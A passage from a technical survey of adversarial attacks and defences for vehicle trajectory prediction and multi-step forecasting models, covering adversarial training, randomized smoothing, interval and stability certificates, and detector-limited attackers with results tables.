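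The method also generates extra training paths by using a simple vehicle model to move recorded cars forwards, backwards, left or right. It keeps the cars in their lanes and penalises paths that come close to other cars.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect of each part by adding the parts one at a time to a smaller AgentFormer without map input. They trained separate models for the two radii, and the table gives the errors in metres.

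| Training | Clean, radius 0.5 | Attacked, radius 0.5 | Clean, radius 1.0 | Attacked, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 6.86 | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.75 | 5.44 | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Deterministic attack | 2.61 | 3.88 | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| … with encoder penalty | 2.29 | 3.76 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| … and clean loss | 2.23 | 3.71 | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| … and extra paths | 2.14 | 3.69 | 2.11 | 3.82 |

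The deterministic attack accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement in robustness over plain adversarial training. The other parts mainly restore clean accuracy, reducing the increase in clean error at a radius of 0.5 from 0.56 to 0.09 metres.

Training needed only two PGD steps. More steps gave similar results, but a single step was worse. In the replanning tests of Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, FGSM, which takes a single step, did as well as PGD.

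### Comparison with earlier defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had shown earlier in 2022 that trajectory prediction is open to such attacks and had proposed several defences. One adds attacked paths to the training data. Others smooth the paths, during training or only when the model is in use, or smooth only those that a detector flags as suspicious. Cao and colleagues compared these defences with RobustTraj on the full AgentFormer:

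| Defence | Clean, radius 0.5 | Attacked, radius 0.5 | Clean, radius 1.0 | Attacked, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 5.09 | 1.86 | 8.57 |
| Attacked paths added to the data | 2.10 | 4.35 | 2.08 | 7.22 |
| Smoothing in training | 2.11 | 4.19 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Smoothing in use | 2.40 | 4.43 | 2.41 | 7.44 |
| Added paths and smoothing in training | 2.17 | 4.14 | 2.13 | 6.62 |
| Detection and smoothing in use | 2.08 | 4.45 | 2.03 | 7.59 |
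| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 1.95 | 2.86 |

At a radius of 0.5, RobustTraj cut the error under attack by 46%, from 5.09 to 2.73, and raised the clean error by less than 3%, from 1.86 to 1.91. Every earlier defence did much worse on both measures.

The increase in clean error is probably larger than 3%, because the undefended model was trained without the extra paths. When Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, generated paths in the same way for an ordinary AgentFormer, its clean error fell from 1.83 to 1.69. RobustTraj's clean error of 1.91 is about 13% higher than that.

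RobustTraj's error under attack hardly grows when the radius doubles. Either the model has become insensitive to most of the perturbation, or 20-step PGD no longer finds its worst inputs. A test with the attack of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, which also limits speed and acceleration, supports the first explanation. Under this attack at a radius of 1.0, the error was 3.34 for the undefended model and 2.21 for RobustTraj. Plain adversarial training gave an error of 3.52, slightly worse than no defence.

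To see whether better predictions prevent accidents, Cao and colleagues connected AgentFormer to a planner that drove a simulated car and kept updating its plan. The attacker distorted the predictions over a series of frames, using a perturbation radius of 1.0. The car collided in 10 cases when it used the undefended model and in none when it used RobustTraj. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not brake or swerve to avoid the car, so the collision count may overstate the danger in real traffic.

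### Training against different directions of attack

Jiao and colleagues found that robustness reduced accuracy on clean data more on another dataset, Argoverse 1, with perturbations limited to one metre. Plain adversarial training reduced the error under attack from 5.17 to 3.79 but raised the clean error from 1.43 to 1.67. Their method also trains the model to recognise whether the car is going straight, left or right, and how closely it follows the car in front. It reduced the error under attack further, to 3.51, with a clean error of 1.75.

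These extra labels helped most against attacks that were not used in training. When models trained against attacks on the average error were tested with an attack that only pushes predictions forwards, the forward error was 1.45 metres with the extra labels and 2.66 metres with plain adversarial training.

Training with random perturbations within the same one-metre limit reduced the error under attack only to 4.62. Random noise was therefore a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations, as in image classification. Larger noise might have worked better, as it did in image denoising.

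### Perturbing acceleration and curvature

An attack that moves each position separately can produce a path that no car could drive. If positions are a tenth of a second apart and the attacker shifts them alternately 8 centimetres left and right, the car would need a sideways acceleration of 32 m/s², more than three times gravity, to follow the path.

*AdvDO* avoids such paths by perturbing the car's control actions, which are its acceleration *a* and the curvature κ of its path. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models via Future State Perturbation*, developed this approach further. Their vehicle model takes the current speed *v*, heading θ and position (*x*, *y*) and computes their values one time step τ later, marked with a prime:

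$$v' = v + \tau a, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \tau \kappa v, \qquad (x', y') = (x, y) + \tau v' \, (\cos\theta', \, \sin\theta') .$$

The attack first runs these equations in reverse to recover the actions behind the recorded path. It then repeats four steps 100 times:

1. Add the current perturbations to the accelerations and curvatures.
2. Run the vehicle model forwards to get the new path.
3. Feed the past part of this path to the prediction model and compute the loss.
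4. Follow the gradient back through both models to the actions and take a PGD step within their bounds.

At every time step, relative bounds limit the change in acceleration to 2 m/s² and the change in curvature to 0.05 per metre. Absolute bounds also keep the resulting acceleration within the range found in the dataset and the resulting curvature to at most 0.2 per metre, a turning radius of five metres. If the recorded curvature is 0.18, for example, the relative bound would allow 0.23, but the absolute bound limits it to 0.20.

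These bounds do not keep the car in its lane. A car that travels straight at 10 m/s and adds a curvature of 0.05 for 11 steps of 0.1 seconds ends up 3.2 metres to the side. The attack therefore also has a position limit of 0.9 metres, the spare width computed above. It adds the term

$$-\ln(0.9 - d)$$

to the loss for each position, where *d* is the distance from the recorded path. The term grows without limit as *d* approaches 0.9, and the attack halves any step that would cross the limit. One version measures *d* from the recorded position at the same moment. Another measures it from the nearest point of the recorded path, so the car may run early or late but not drift sideways.

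The paths are drivable only under this vehicle model, which does not include tyre grip. At 15 m/s, an extra curvature of 0.05 adds a sideways acceleration of about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually provide.

### Keeping the recorded future within reach

A perturbed history can be drivable and still make the recorded future impossible. For example, a car that turned left in the recording might swing so far to the right in the perturbed history that the turn is no longer feasible. If the model then predicts that the car will go straight on, the prediction is right, but it is counted as an error because it differs from the recorded left turn.

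Schumann and colleagues therefore perturb the future actions as well and require the future path to stay within 0.9 metres of the recorded one. This rules out pasts from which the car could not continue roughly as it did. The method reduces the difference between the recorded future and the correct answer, but it still measures error as the distance to the recorded future.

They tested the attack on Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model, with 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator. The model received 1.2 seconds of past motion and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. The table shows attacks meant to increase the average displacement error (ADE), which could move each past position at most 0.9 metres from where it was recorded. The ADE is averaged over 100 predicted paths, and the last two columns describe the average past path.

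| Attack | ADE (m) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Curvature (1/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Positions | 4.045 | 53.4 | 20.9 |
| Positions, with limits from data statistics | 3.073 | 49.4 | 20.1 |
| Actions | 1.030 | 1.7 | 0.006 |
| Actions, with the future path limited | 0.250 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

The attacks on positions required the vehicle to accelerate at more than five times the acceleration of gravity and to make turns with a radius of five centimetres. The attacks on control actions stayed close to normal driving and still more than doubled the prediction error, even with the future path limited.

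The worst case is well above 0.250, because an attack on the error at the final time step raised the average error to 0.581 under the same limits. The attack that reached only 0.250 targeted the average error directly, but it moved the past path by at most 0.15 metres on average, a sixth of what the limit allows. Some of the apparent drop from 1.030 to 0.250 therefore arose because the search stopped too early.

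The researchers also designed an attack that hides a coming collision by making the car drive into the other vehicle while barely changing its past path. With perturbed actions, 72% of the new futures ended in a collision, while the predictions stayed about as close to the recorded path as without an attack. The largest shift in the past path averaged only about 7 centimetres. No model could infer a later swerve from so small a change, so the result is better evidence of how much a driver can do in 1.2 seconds than of a weakness in Trajectron++.

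### Newer models and randomized smoothing

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, tested newer models against the attack on actions, using rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts. With perturbations limited to one metre, ADAPT's error rose from 1.74 to 2.32, AutoBot's from 1.65 to 14.5, and Wayformer's from 1.36 to 10.2.

The researchers conclude that even small perturbations can defeat these two models and that attacks transfer between models. But some of the error may arise because the attack also smooths and recomputes every path, which may by itself produce inputs unlike the training data. This could explain why the errors were almost the same at limits of 0.25 and 1 metre, and why paths optimised against a different model increased the error just as much. A test with recomputed but unperturbed paths would show how much of the error comes from the perturbations.

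*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that needs no adversarial training. The defence makes 20 noisy copies of the past path and averages the resulting predictions. It adds the noise to either the positions or the control actions, scaled so that both shift the path by roughly the same amount. The table gives errors on rounD for noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres.

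| Model and noise | Clean | Attacked, limit 0.25 m | Attacked, limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, no noise | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| ADAPT, positions | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| ADAPT, actions | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, no noise | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++, positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, actions | 0.53 | 2.82 | 4.88 |
| Trajectron++, actions, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |

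For ADAPT, adding noise to the control actions improved every score, while adding it to the positions nearly tripled the clean error. Trajectron++ did better with noise in the positions unless training also included the noise. Its clean error rose in every setting and at least tripled in some. If the researchers computed the attacks on the unsmoothed models, the figures also overstate the protection, because an attacker could optimise against the averaged prediction.

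Smoothing can also provide certificates. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses it to guarantee bounds on predicted pedestrian positions. *TrajRS* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that predictions stay within a safe distance of the true path.

### What bounds on actions gain

When perturbations are bounded in control actions, a change in acceleration or curvature shifts all later positions smoothly, so the attacker can't create a false speed by moving two neighbouring positions in opposite directions. On nuScenes, an attack that moved each position freely within a radius of one metre raised AgentFormer's error from 1.86 to 8.57. *AdvDO*, with a tolerance of one metre, raised it from 1.83 to 3.39. The two attacks differ in other details, but the comparison suggests that most of the increase in error from the first attack at this radius came from paths that no car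 could drive.

The perturbed paths also look normal to people. Cao and colleagues showed 50 of *AdvDO*'s paths to five licensed drivers. On average, the drivers judged only about two of the 50 to break traffic rules. A simple check for impossible accelerations would catch many attacks that perturb positions directly, but not *AdvDO*'s.

Realistic attacks were also more useful for training. Adversarial training with *AdvDO* lowered AgentFormer's error under that attack from 3.39 to 2.54. Training with an attack on positions lowered it only to 2.81, and raised the error under the position attack itself from 2.34 to 2.72. On clean data, the miss rate (the share of cases in which the predictions stray too far from the real path) rose from 28% to 35% with *AdvDO* and to 38% with the attack on positions.

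Bounds on actions are appropriate only if the attacker has to drive the perturbed path. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, 2025) describes an attack that places objects near a vehicle so that a self-driving car's laser scanner reports wrong positions for that vehicle over several frames. These positions need not form a path that any car could follow. For such attacks, and for ordinary tracking errors, a radius in metres around each position is the better model.

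## Forecasting many steps ahead: error bounds and a budget set by a detector

When a dynamics model forecasts several steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in, an error in one predicted state perturbs the next input. The size of the final error depends mainly on whether the model shrinks or amplifies differences between states.

### How a one-step error grows

Suppose that a change in the state moves the model's prediction by at most *L* times the size of the change, and that a change in the action moves it by at most *K* times. Compare a forecast that uses the recorded actions *a*ₜ with one whose actions differ by up to the perturbation radius εₐ. Let *e*ₜ be the distance between the two predicted states, *s*ₜ and *s̃*ₜ. Changing the state and the action one after the other gives

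$$e_{t+1} \le \| f(\tilde s_t, a_t+\delta) - f(s_t, a_t+\delta) \| + \| f(s_t, a_t+\delta) - f(s_t, a_t) \| \le L e_t + K \epsilon_a .$$

After *h* steps the bound is

$$e_h \le L^h e_0 + K \epsilon_a \left( 1 + L + \dots + L^{h-1} \right) .$$

The sum in brackets equals (1 − *L*ʰ)/(1 − *L*), or *h* if *L* = 1. In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) prove the same formula for any disturbance of limited size at each step.

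With *K* = 0.5 and an action radius of 0.2, each step adds 0.1. If both forecasts start from the same state, the bounds are:

| Step | *L* = 0.9 | *L* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.464 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.611 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.772 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.949 |
| 8 | 0.570 | 1.144 |
| 9 | 0.613 | 1.358 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 1.594 |

At ten steps the two bounds differ by a factor of 2.4. At fifty steps the bound for *L* = 0.9 is 0.995, close to its limit of 1, while the bound for *L* = 1.1 is 116. An initial state error of 0.1 would add 0.035 to the ten-step bound for *L* = 0.9 and 0.26 for *L* = 1.1.

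The model's own errors grow in the same way. If its one-step prediction from the true state is off by at most η, adding η to the formula at every step bounds the forecast's distance from the real system. An η of 0.02 adds 0.13 to the bound after ten steps when *L* = 0.9 and 0.32 when *L* = 1.1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound of this type for models that predict a probability distribution over next states.

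A small *L* helps only if the real system also brings nearby states together. Suppose the true dynamics multiply the state by 1.1 and the model multiplies it by 0.9. The model then predicts 0.9 instead of 1.1 from a state of 1, so η is 0.2 for states of magnitude up to 1. Its forecasts are wrong even when the input is unperturbed, although it resists perturbations well.

Adversarial training that perturbs the state can keep the forecast error bounded. Let *A* be the largest one-step error within a state radius εₛ and an action radius εₐ. If *A* is no larger than εₛ, the first prediction is within εₛ of the recorded state, so its error is one of the perturbations that *A* already covers. The second prediction is then also off by at most *A*, and the same holds for every later step of the recorded trajectory. In the example with *L* = 0.9, a model without errors of its own has *A* = 0.9εₛ +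 0.1, which meets the condition for any state radius of at least 1. With *L* = 1.1, no state radius meets it. The argument needs a certified upper bound on *A*, since an attack may miss the worst error.

### Measured growth in learned models

Bhand and Joshi estimated how strongly latent world models amplify differences between states. They ran the model for 20 steps from pairs of latent states, using the same actions for both, and divided the final distance by the initial one. They report the 95th percentile of this ratio, so one pair in twenty had a larger ratio. They then retrained the models with an extra loss term that penalises errors when the model runs on its own predictions for up to 20 steps.

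Without the extra term, the ratio was 2.5 for a simulated pendulum, 3.0 for CartPole (a cart that balances a pole) and 5.0 for videos of moving digits. A ratio of 2.5 over 20 steps corresponds to an average *L* of about 1.05 per step. With the extra term at a weight of 0.8, the ratio fell to 1.0 for the videos and 1.7 for the pendulum, but stayed near 3 for CartPole.

Prediction error did not always follow this ratio. On the videos, the error after 20 steps halved as the ratio fell, but on CartPole the error also dropped even though the model amplified differences as much as before. So a model can become more accurate over long horizons without a better worst-case bound.

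*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that *L* above 1 is normal in tasks such as handling objects, where small differences in contact lead to different outcomes. It proposes training a model to predict the state many steps ahead directly, without using its own predictions as inputs. The error is then no longer multiplied by *L* at each step, but it can still grow with the horizon because the relation between the present and a distant state may be harder to learn.

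### Certificates from intervals

The constants *L* and *K* are hard to bound tightly for a neural network. Interval propagation doesn't need them. It replaces each input with the range of values the adversary can choose, then computes a range for each intermediate quantity and finally for the output. The output range always contains the true output.

In the cart model from the opening section, *f*(*v*, *a*) = *v* + *a* − 2*a*², for example, the velocity lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the push between −0.4 and 0.4. The square of the push lies between 0 and 0.16, so the last term lies between −0.32 and 0. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives a prediction between 0.18 and 1.5. The recorded outcome is 0.9, so the error is at most 0.72 and the squared error at most 0.518. This is the exact worst case, whereas the certificate from slopes was 1.54.

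The upper end of the range is too high, since the model never predicts more than 1.225. Interval arithmetic combines a push of 0.4 with a squared push of 0, even though the two can't occur together. In a deep network the same quantity enters many calculations, so these impossible combinations accumulate.

Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, applied bounds of this kind to medical forecasts. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a continuous-time dynamics model in which a network outputs the rate at which the state changes and a numerical solver adds up these changes in small time steps. Ordinary solvers adapt the step size to the input, so a range of inputs leads to infinitely many sequences of steps. They restricted the solver to a discrete set of step sizes and merged all sequences that reach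 the same time with the same step size. They also used linear bounds, which track how each quantity depends on the input and so exclude some impossible combinations of values.

They used 8,000 hospital records, each covering up to 48 hours and 35 irregularly measured quantities. The model predicted the last measurement without seeing the preceding 6, 12 or 24 hours. A forecast counted as robust if the worst perturbation raised its absolute error by no more than 10% plus 0.01. Certified training minimised the interval bound instead of the error that an attack finds. The table uses a maximum-norm test radius of 0.1, and most inputs have a standard deviation of 1.

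| Hidden hours and training | Clean error | Robust against PGD | Certified robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, ordinary | 0.474 | 14% | 0% |
| 6, certified with radius 0.1 | 0.511 | 77% | 60% |
| 6, certified with radius 0.2 | 0.576 | 96% | 93% |
| 24, ordinary | 0.512 | 24% | 0% |
| 24, certified with radius 0.1 | 0.515 | 78% | 68% |
| 24, certified with radius 0.2 | 0.537 | 92% | 89% |

The bounds certified none of the ordinary models' six-hour forecasts, even at half the test radius in the table, where 54% of them withstood PGD. After certified training, the share certified at that smaller radius was at most 5 percentage points below the share that withstood PGD, because such training tends to produce models for which interval bounds are tight. At the full radius, the certificates covered more than three quarters of the forecasts that withstood PGD.

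At the larger training radius, the clean error rose by 22% for the six-hour task and by 5% for the 24-hour task. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that the error rose more for the six-hour task because the model reads more measurements, and each one adds a step that widens the intervals.

### Why intervals can grow while the state shrinks

Over many steps, intervals can widen without limit even for a model that brings all states together. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with two state coordinates. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to 85% of its length and then changes each coordinate by up to ε/2. The state always stays within 4.7ε of the origin. But interval propagation must enclose each rotated box in a larger upright box. After 20 steps the box reaches 93ε in each direction, and it keeps growing by a factor of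 about 1.2 per step.

The multi-step formula gives both results, depending on the norm. In the Euclidean norm this model has *L* = 0.85, so the bound levels off at 4.7ε. In the maximum norm it has *L* = 1.2, and the bound exactly equals the size of the box. A rotated disc is still a disc, so propagating discs instead of boxes avoids the growth here. Boxes don't cause this growth in models that update each coordinate separately with a nonnegative multiplier. Xie and Alanwar study classifiers of long sequences, but the geometry is the same for a regression model that takes its own predictions as inputs.

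### Certificates from averaged predictions

Randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input, also gives certificates. The one by Zhang and Frank in the opening section needs only the variance *C* of the noisy predictions. Their tighter version also estimates the gradient *G* of the averaged prediction. For a perturbation of Euclidean length *R* and noise of standard deviation σ, the average can shift by at most

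$$R \|G\|_2 + \sqrt{C - \sigma^2 \|G\|_2^2} \; \sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - R^2/\sigma^2} .$$

The first term is the shift of a linear model with this gradient. The second covers the part of the variance that a linear model can't explain. For a linear model the second term is zero, so the certificate equals the exact shift. With a slope, noise level and perturbation all equal to 1, a bound based on the variance alone would be 1.31 instead of 1.

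Zhang and Frank tested their certificates on a network that predicts the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. Using the gradient raised the average certified radius from 0.09 to 0.21, where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. For a network that predicts a person's age from a photograph, with a tolerance of 6 years, the average radius rose from 1.65 to 2.15.

A PGD search for the smallest perturbation that broke the 10-degree tolerance gives an estimate of how loose the certificates are. At a noise level of 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.146 and the average radius found by PGD was 0.504. The ratio of the PGD radius to the certified radius averaged 3.4 over 82 digits. For the other 18, PGD found no violation within a radius of 5, so the gap there could be much wider. Part of the gap may be due to PGD missing smaller perturbations.

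For two of the 100 digits, PGD violated the tolerance with perturbations inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute these failures to sampling error. Interval propagation does not fail this way, but it requires access to the network's internal calculations.

Smoothing can also treat a whole ten-step forecast as one function, so the looseness of its bound does not multiply from step to step. But if the model amplifies noise over those ten steps, the variance *C* is large and the certified radius is small.

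### A neural differential equation with a stability constraint

Another approach trains the model to bring different states together. Pouladi (2026), in *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs*, proposes this for neural ODEs that take a measured input *u*, such as a motor voltage. The method also learns a second network that maps each state and input to a matrix *M*, which defines how to measure distances. This helps because the same model can shrink distances in one norm and enlarge them in another, as the rotating example above shows.

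Let *A* now be the matrix of the model's slopes with respect to the state. The stability condition is

$$\dot M + A^\top M + M A \preceq -2 \lambda M ,$$

where the dot denotes the rate of change over time and the inequality means that the difference between the two sides has no positive eigenvalue. Distances measured with *M* then shrink at a rate of at least λ. The certificate compares two trajectories of the model whose initial states, inputs and unknown disturbances *w* all differ:

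$$\|x_1(t) - x_2(t)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{\bar m}{\underline m}} \, e^{-\lambda t} \|x_1(0) - x_2(0)\| + \frac{b_u \max \|u_1 - u_2\| + b_w \max \|w_1 - w_2\|}{\lambda \sqrt{\underline m}} .$$

The eigenvalues of *M* lie between the two *m* constants, and *b*ᵤ and *b*_w measure how strongly inputs and disturbances act on the state. The effect of an initial mismatch fades, while a lasting mismatch in the input or disturbance leaves a bounded error. If the *m* constants are 1 and 4, *b*ᵤ is 1 and λ is 0.5, an initial difference of 0.1 contributes at most 0.0013 after 10 time units. A constant input difference of 0.05 contributes at most 0.1, however long the forecast runs.

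The certificate has demanding assumptions:

- The stability condition must hold everywhere in a region that the trajectories never leave. Training only penalises violations at sampled points, so proving the condition would take an additional method such as interval propagation.
- The input must change continuously. Sudden jumps in a command need separate treatment.
- The certificate covers the learned model. Extending it to the real system requires a bound on the difference between the two.

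The constraint also rules out systems with more than one stable outcome under the same input, such as a ball that can come to rest in either of two hollows. A model that pulls all trajectories together can represent only one of those outcomes.

The paper contains no evidence on accuracy. Pouladi had not run the experiments and labels every number in the results table, including those for unconstrained neural ODEs, as an illustrative placeholder.

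An earlier paper with a similar constraint, *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models* (Pouladi, 2026), does compare its model with others. On a driven oscillator, the squared error after 200 steps was 0.001 with the constraint, 0.022 for the best competing model and 0.189 for a standard neural ODE. The paper does not report how much these errors vary across training runs. It also calls its test systems chaotic, which means that nearby trajectories separate exponentially, and a model that satisfies the stability condition cannot reproduce this. Either the systems were not chaotic in these tests or the trained model did not satisfy the condition.

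### What a guaranteed limit costs in accuracy

Better evidence comes from *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021), which structures a discrete-time model so that it is stable whatever parameters training produces. The user can also limit the model's sensitivity, defined as the change in the whole output sequence divided by the change in the input sequence, both measured in the Euclidean norm. One test used vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet. The model predicts the readings of three accelerometers while a device shakes the wing, and the error is given as a percentage of the size of the measured signal.

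| Guaranteed limit on sensitivity | Largest sensitivity found by attack | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| None, stability only | 91.0 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |

With stability as the only requirement, the model was slightly more accurate than an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) of about the same size. A limit of 100 reduced the observed sensitivity by a third and raised the clean error by 6%. Tighter limits raised the error much more, and at a limit of 10 it was 85% higher than with stability alone. The guarantee is fairly tight at that limit, because the attack reached 88% of it.

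Other results on how stability constraints affect accuracy are mixed. *Learning the Simplest Neural ODE* (2025) cites earlier work in which a stability constraint made predictions of complex stable systems more accurate. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) warns, based on image classification, that such constraints can reduce accuracy. For neural ODEs, *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) builds a weak form of the stability condition into the model itself, so the condition also holds between sampled points.

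### An adversary limited by a detector

All of these bounds assume a known perturbation radius. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, instead limit the adversary by the risk of detection. Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a state-space model: it keeps an internal state, updates it by a linear rule with each new reading, and feeds its own predictions back to forecast further ahead. In the main experiment, it predicts one customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours from the previous 84 hours.

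The adversary adds a signal *a* to the readings *y*. A detector scores how unusual the received data look and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate α is the share of genuine data that also triggers an alarm. A lower threshold restricts *a* more tightly but causes more false alarms, so the operator chooses a threshold with a tolerable α.

An attack is stealthy if it does not raise the alarm rate above α. With 𝒮_α as the set of stealthy attacks, ℓ as the number of past readings and *h* as the forecast horizon, training aims to solve

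$$\min_f \; \max_{a \in \mathcal{S}_\alpha} \; \frac{1}{H} \sum_{j} \big\| f(y_{j-\ell+1:j} + a_{j-\ell+1:j}) - y_{j+1:j+h} \big\|_2^2 .$$

The sum runs over all *H* windows in the data, and the subscripts mark the first and last reading of each window. The target is the customer's true electricity use, so keeping it fixed is correct, as in state estimation. The constraint contains no norm, so it allows a perturbation of any size unless the detector would flag it.

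Anand and Pappas first train the forecaster on clean data. They then repeatedly select a batch of windows, use PGD to find perturbations that raise the forecast error without triggering the detector, and fine-tune the forecaster on the altered readings with the clean targets. They do this with two detectors. One is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings to two numbers and tries to reconstruct the readings from them. Its score is the reconstruction error. The other detector's score is the size of the prediction error. For comparison, they also train with an ordinary fixed limit on the perturbation.

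### When the forecast error grows exponentially

To find out what makes the forecaster vulnerable, Anand and Pappas analysed a simplified version with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and no nonlinear parts. Its forecast is then a matrix *H* times the past readings, where *H* no longer stands for the number of windows. A perturbation of Euclidean length 1 can shift the forecast by at most the largest singular value of this matrix, which satisfies

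$$\frac{1}{\sqrt h} \|H\|_1 \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(H) \;\le\; \sqrt{\ell} \, \|H\|_1 .$$

The norm ‖*H*‖₁ is the most that a one-unit change in one past reading can change the forecast, summed over all *h* hours.

Each entry of *H* contains powers of three matrices, and a matrix's powers grow exponentially if it has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value. The encoder and decoder matrices act once per past reading, so if either has such an eigenvalue, the bound can grow exponentially with the window length ℓ. The third matrix describes the decoder when it feeds its own predictions back, and if it has such an eigenvalue, the bound can grow exponentially with the horizon *h*. In an 84-hour window, the earliest reading passes through 83 further updates, so an eigenvalue of 1.1 could amplify its effect about 2,700 times, while an eigenvalue of 0.9 would nearly erase it.

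In simulations with a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose with both the window length and the horizon, but these tests don't confirm exponential growth. In the models with different window lengths, the encoder's largest eigenvalue was between 0.87 and 0.93, so the encoder was stable. In the models with different horizons, the largest eigenvalue of the decoder with feedback was almost exactly 1. The analysis also gives a bound that grows with the square root of the decoder's state dimension, but increasing this dimension from 2 to 6 raised the error only from 4.04 to 4.11.

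### Results on electricity use

The table gives mean absolute errors in kilowatts over 50 test windows spread across a year. Each adversarially trained model was tested against the kind of attack it was trained on.

| Limit on the attack | Clean error | Length of attack | Error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 48.18 | – | – | – |
| Autoencoder detector | 46.36 | 634 | 224.9 | 0.35 |
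| Prediction-error detector | 46.20 | 236 | 107.9 | 0.46 |
| Fixed limit on the input | 46.35 | 397 | 153.9 | 0.39 |

Anand and Pappas report that training against a detector-limited adversary reduces adversarial error by up to 10%. That figure compares error per unit of attack, which was 0.35 with the autoencoder and 0.39 with the fixed limit. Without rounding, the reduction is closer to 9%. The error itself was 46% higher with the autoencoder, because that detector let through a 60% larger perturbation. Testing both models on the same attacks would show which is more robust. The table also omits the original model's error under attack, so it does not show how much adversarial training helped on this dataset.

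On clean data, all three fine-tuned models had an error about 4% below that of the original, which Anand and Pappas attribute to less overfitting. The three errors are nearly identical, so the additional training may explain the improvement, regardless of the attack. Fine-tuning on clean data for the same time would separate the two explanations.

The researchers also conclude that the autoencoder is more robust than the prediction-error detector, again because the error per unit of attack is lower. But the damage an undetected attacker can do matters more to an operator, and it was twice as large with the autoencoder. The autoencoder also raised four to five false alarms a month, compared with two to three a year for the other detector.

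However, the low error with the prediction-error detector is weak evidence of the forecaster's robustness. In the printed algorithm, the attack stops when the Euclidean length of the forecast error over the 12 hours exceeds 400. This limits the mean absolute error to 400/√12, or about 115 kilowatts, for any model, and the measured error of 107.9 kilowatts is close to that limit.

### Results on the Monash datasets

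Anand and Pappas repeated the experiment with the autoencoder detector on three datasets from the Monash time series collection. Here they also attacked the original models.

| Dataset | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

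The error under attack fell by 5% for traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for births. Only the traffic result shows a clear gain in robustness, and it came with a 6% higher clean error. For river flow, the clean error fell by 31%, while the error added by the attack almost doubled, from 1.44 to 2.75. The fine-tuned model did better under attack because its forecasts were more accurate overall. For births, the attack raised the error by only about 0.3% both before and after training, so there was hardly any vulnerability to remove.

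PGD may also have been a weak test. Anand and Pappas tried a second type of stealthy attack on the original models with the prediction-error detector, and it caused larger errors than PGD on all three datasets. The error was 0.261 instead of 0.069 for traffic, and 922 instead of 380 for births. The PGD errors for these two datasets are therefore far below the worst case, and training against PGD may leave the forecaster exposed to stronger attacks that the detector also misses.

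## Whether the correct prediction changes with the perturbed input

A fixed target is correct when the perturbation affects only the measurement, as with a falsified electricity reading, noise in a photograph or a laser scanner that records a car in the wrong place. But when a motor pushes harder or a driver actually moves left, the system's next state changes too, and a fixed target trains the model to predict an outcome that would not have occurred.

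*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) studies the first situation for an agent that chooses actions from observations. The attacker alters only the observation, so the environment still transitions from the true state. The training targets therefore use the true state and the true next state.

When a sensor is noisy, the prediction should respond less strongly to the input. Suppose the outcome equals a cart's true position, and the sensor's random error has half the standard deviation of the position. The best linear prediction multiplies the reading (measured from the average position) by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, because part of any unusual reading is probably error. If the cart really is at the unusual position, multiplying by 0.8 makes the prediction wrong.

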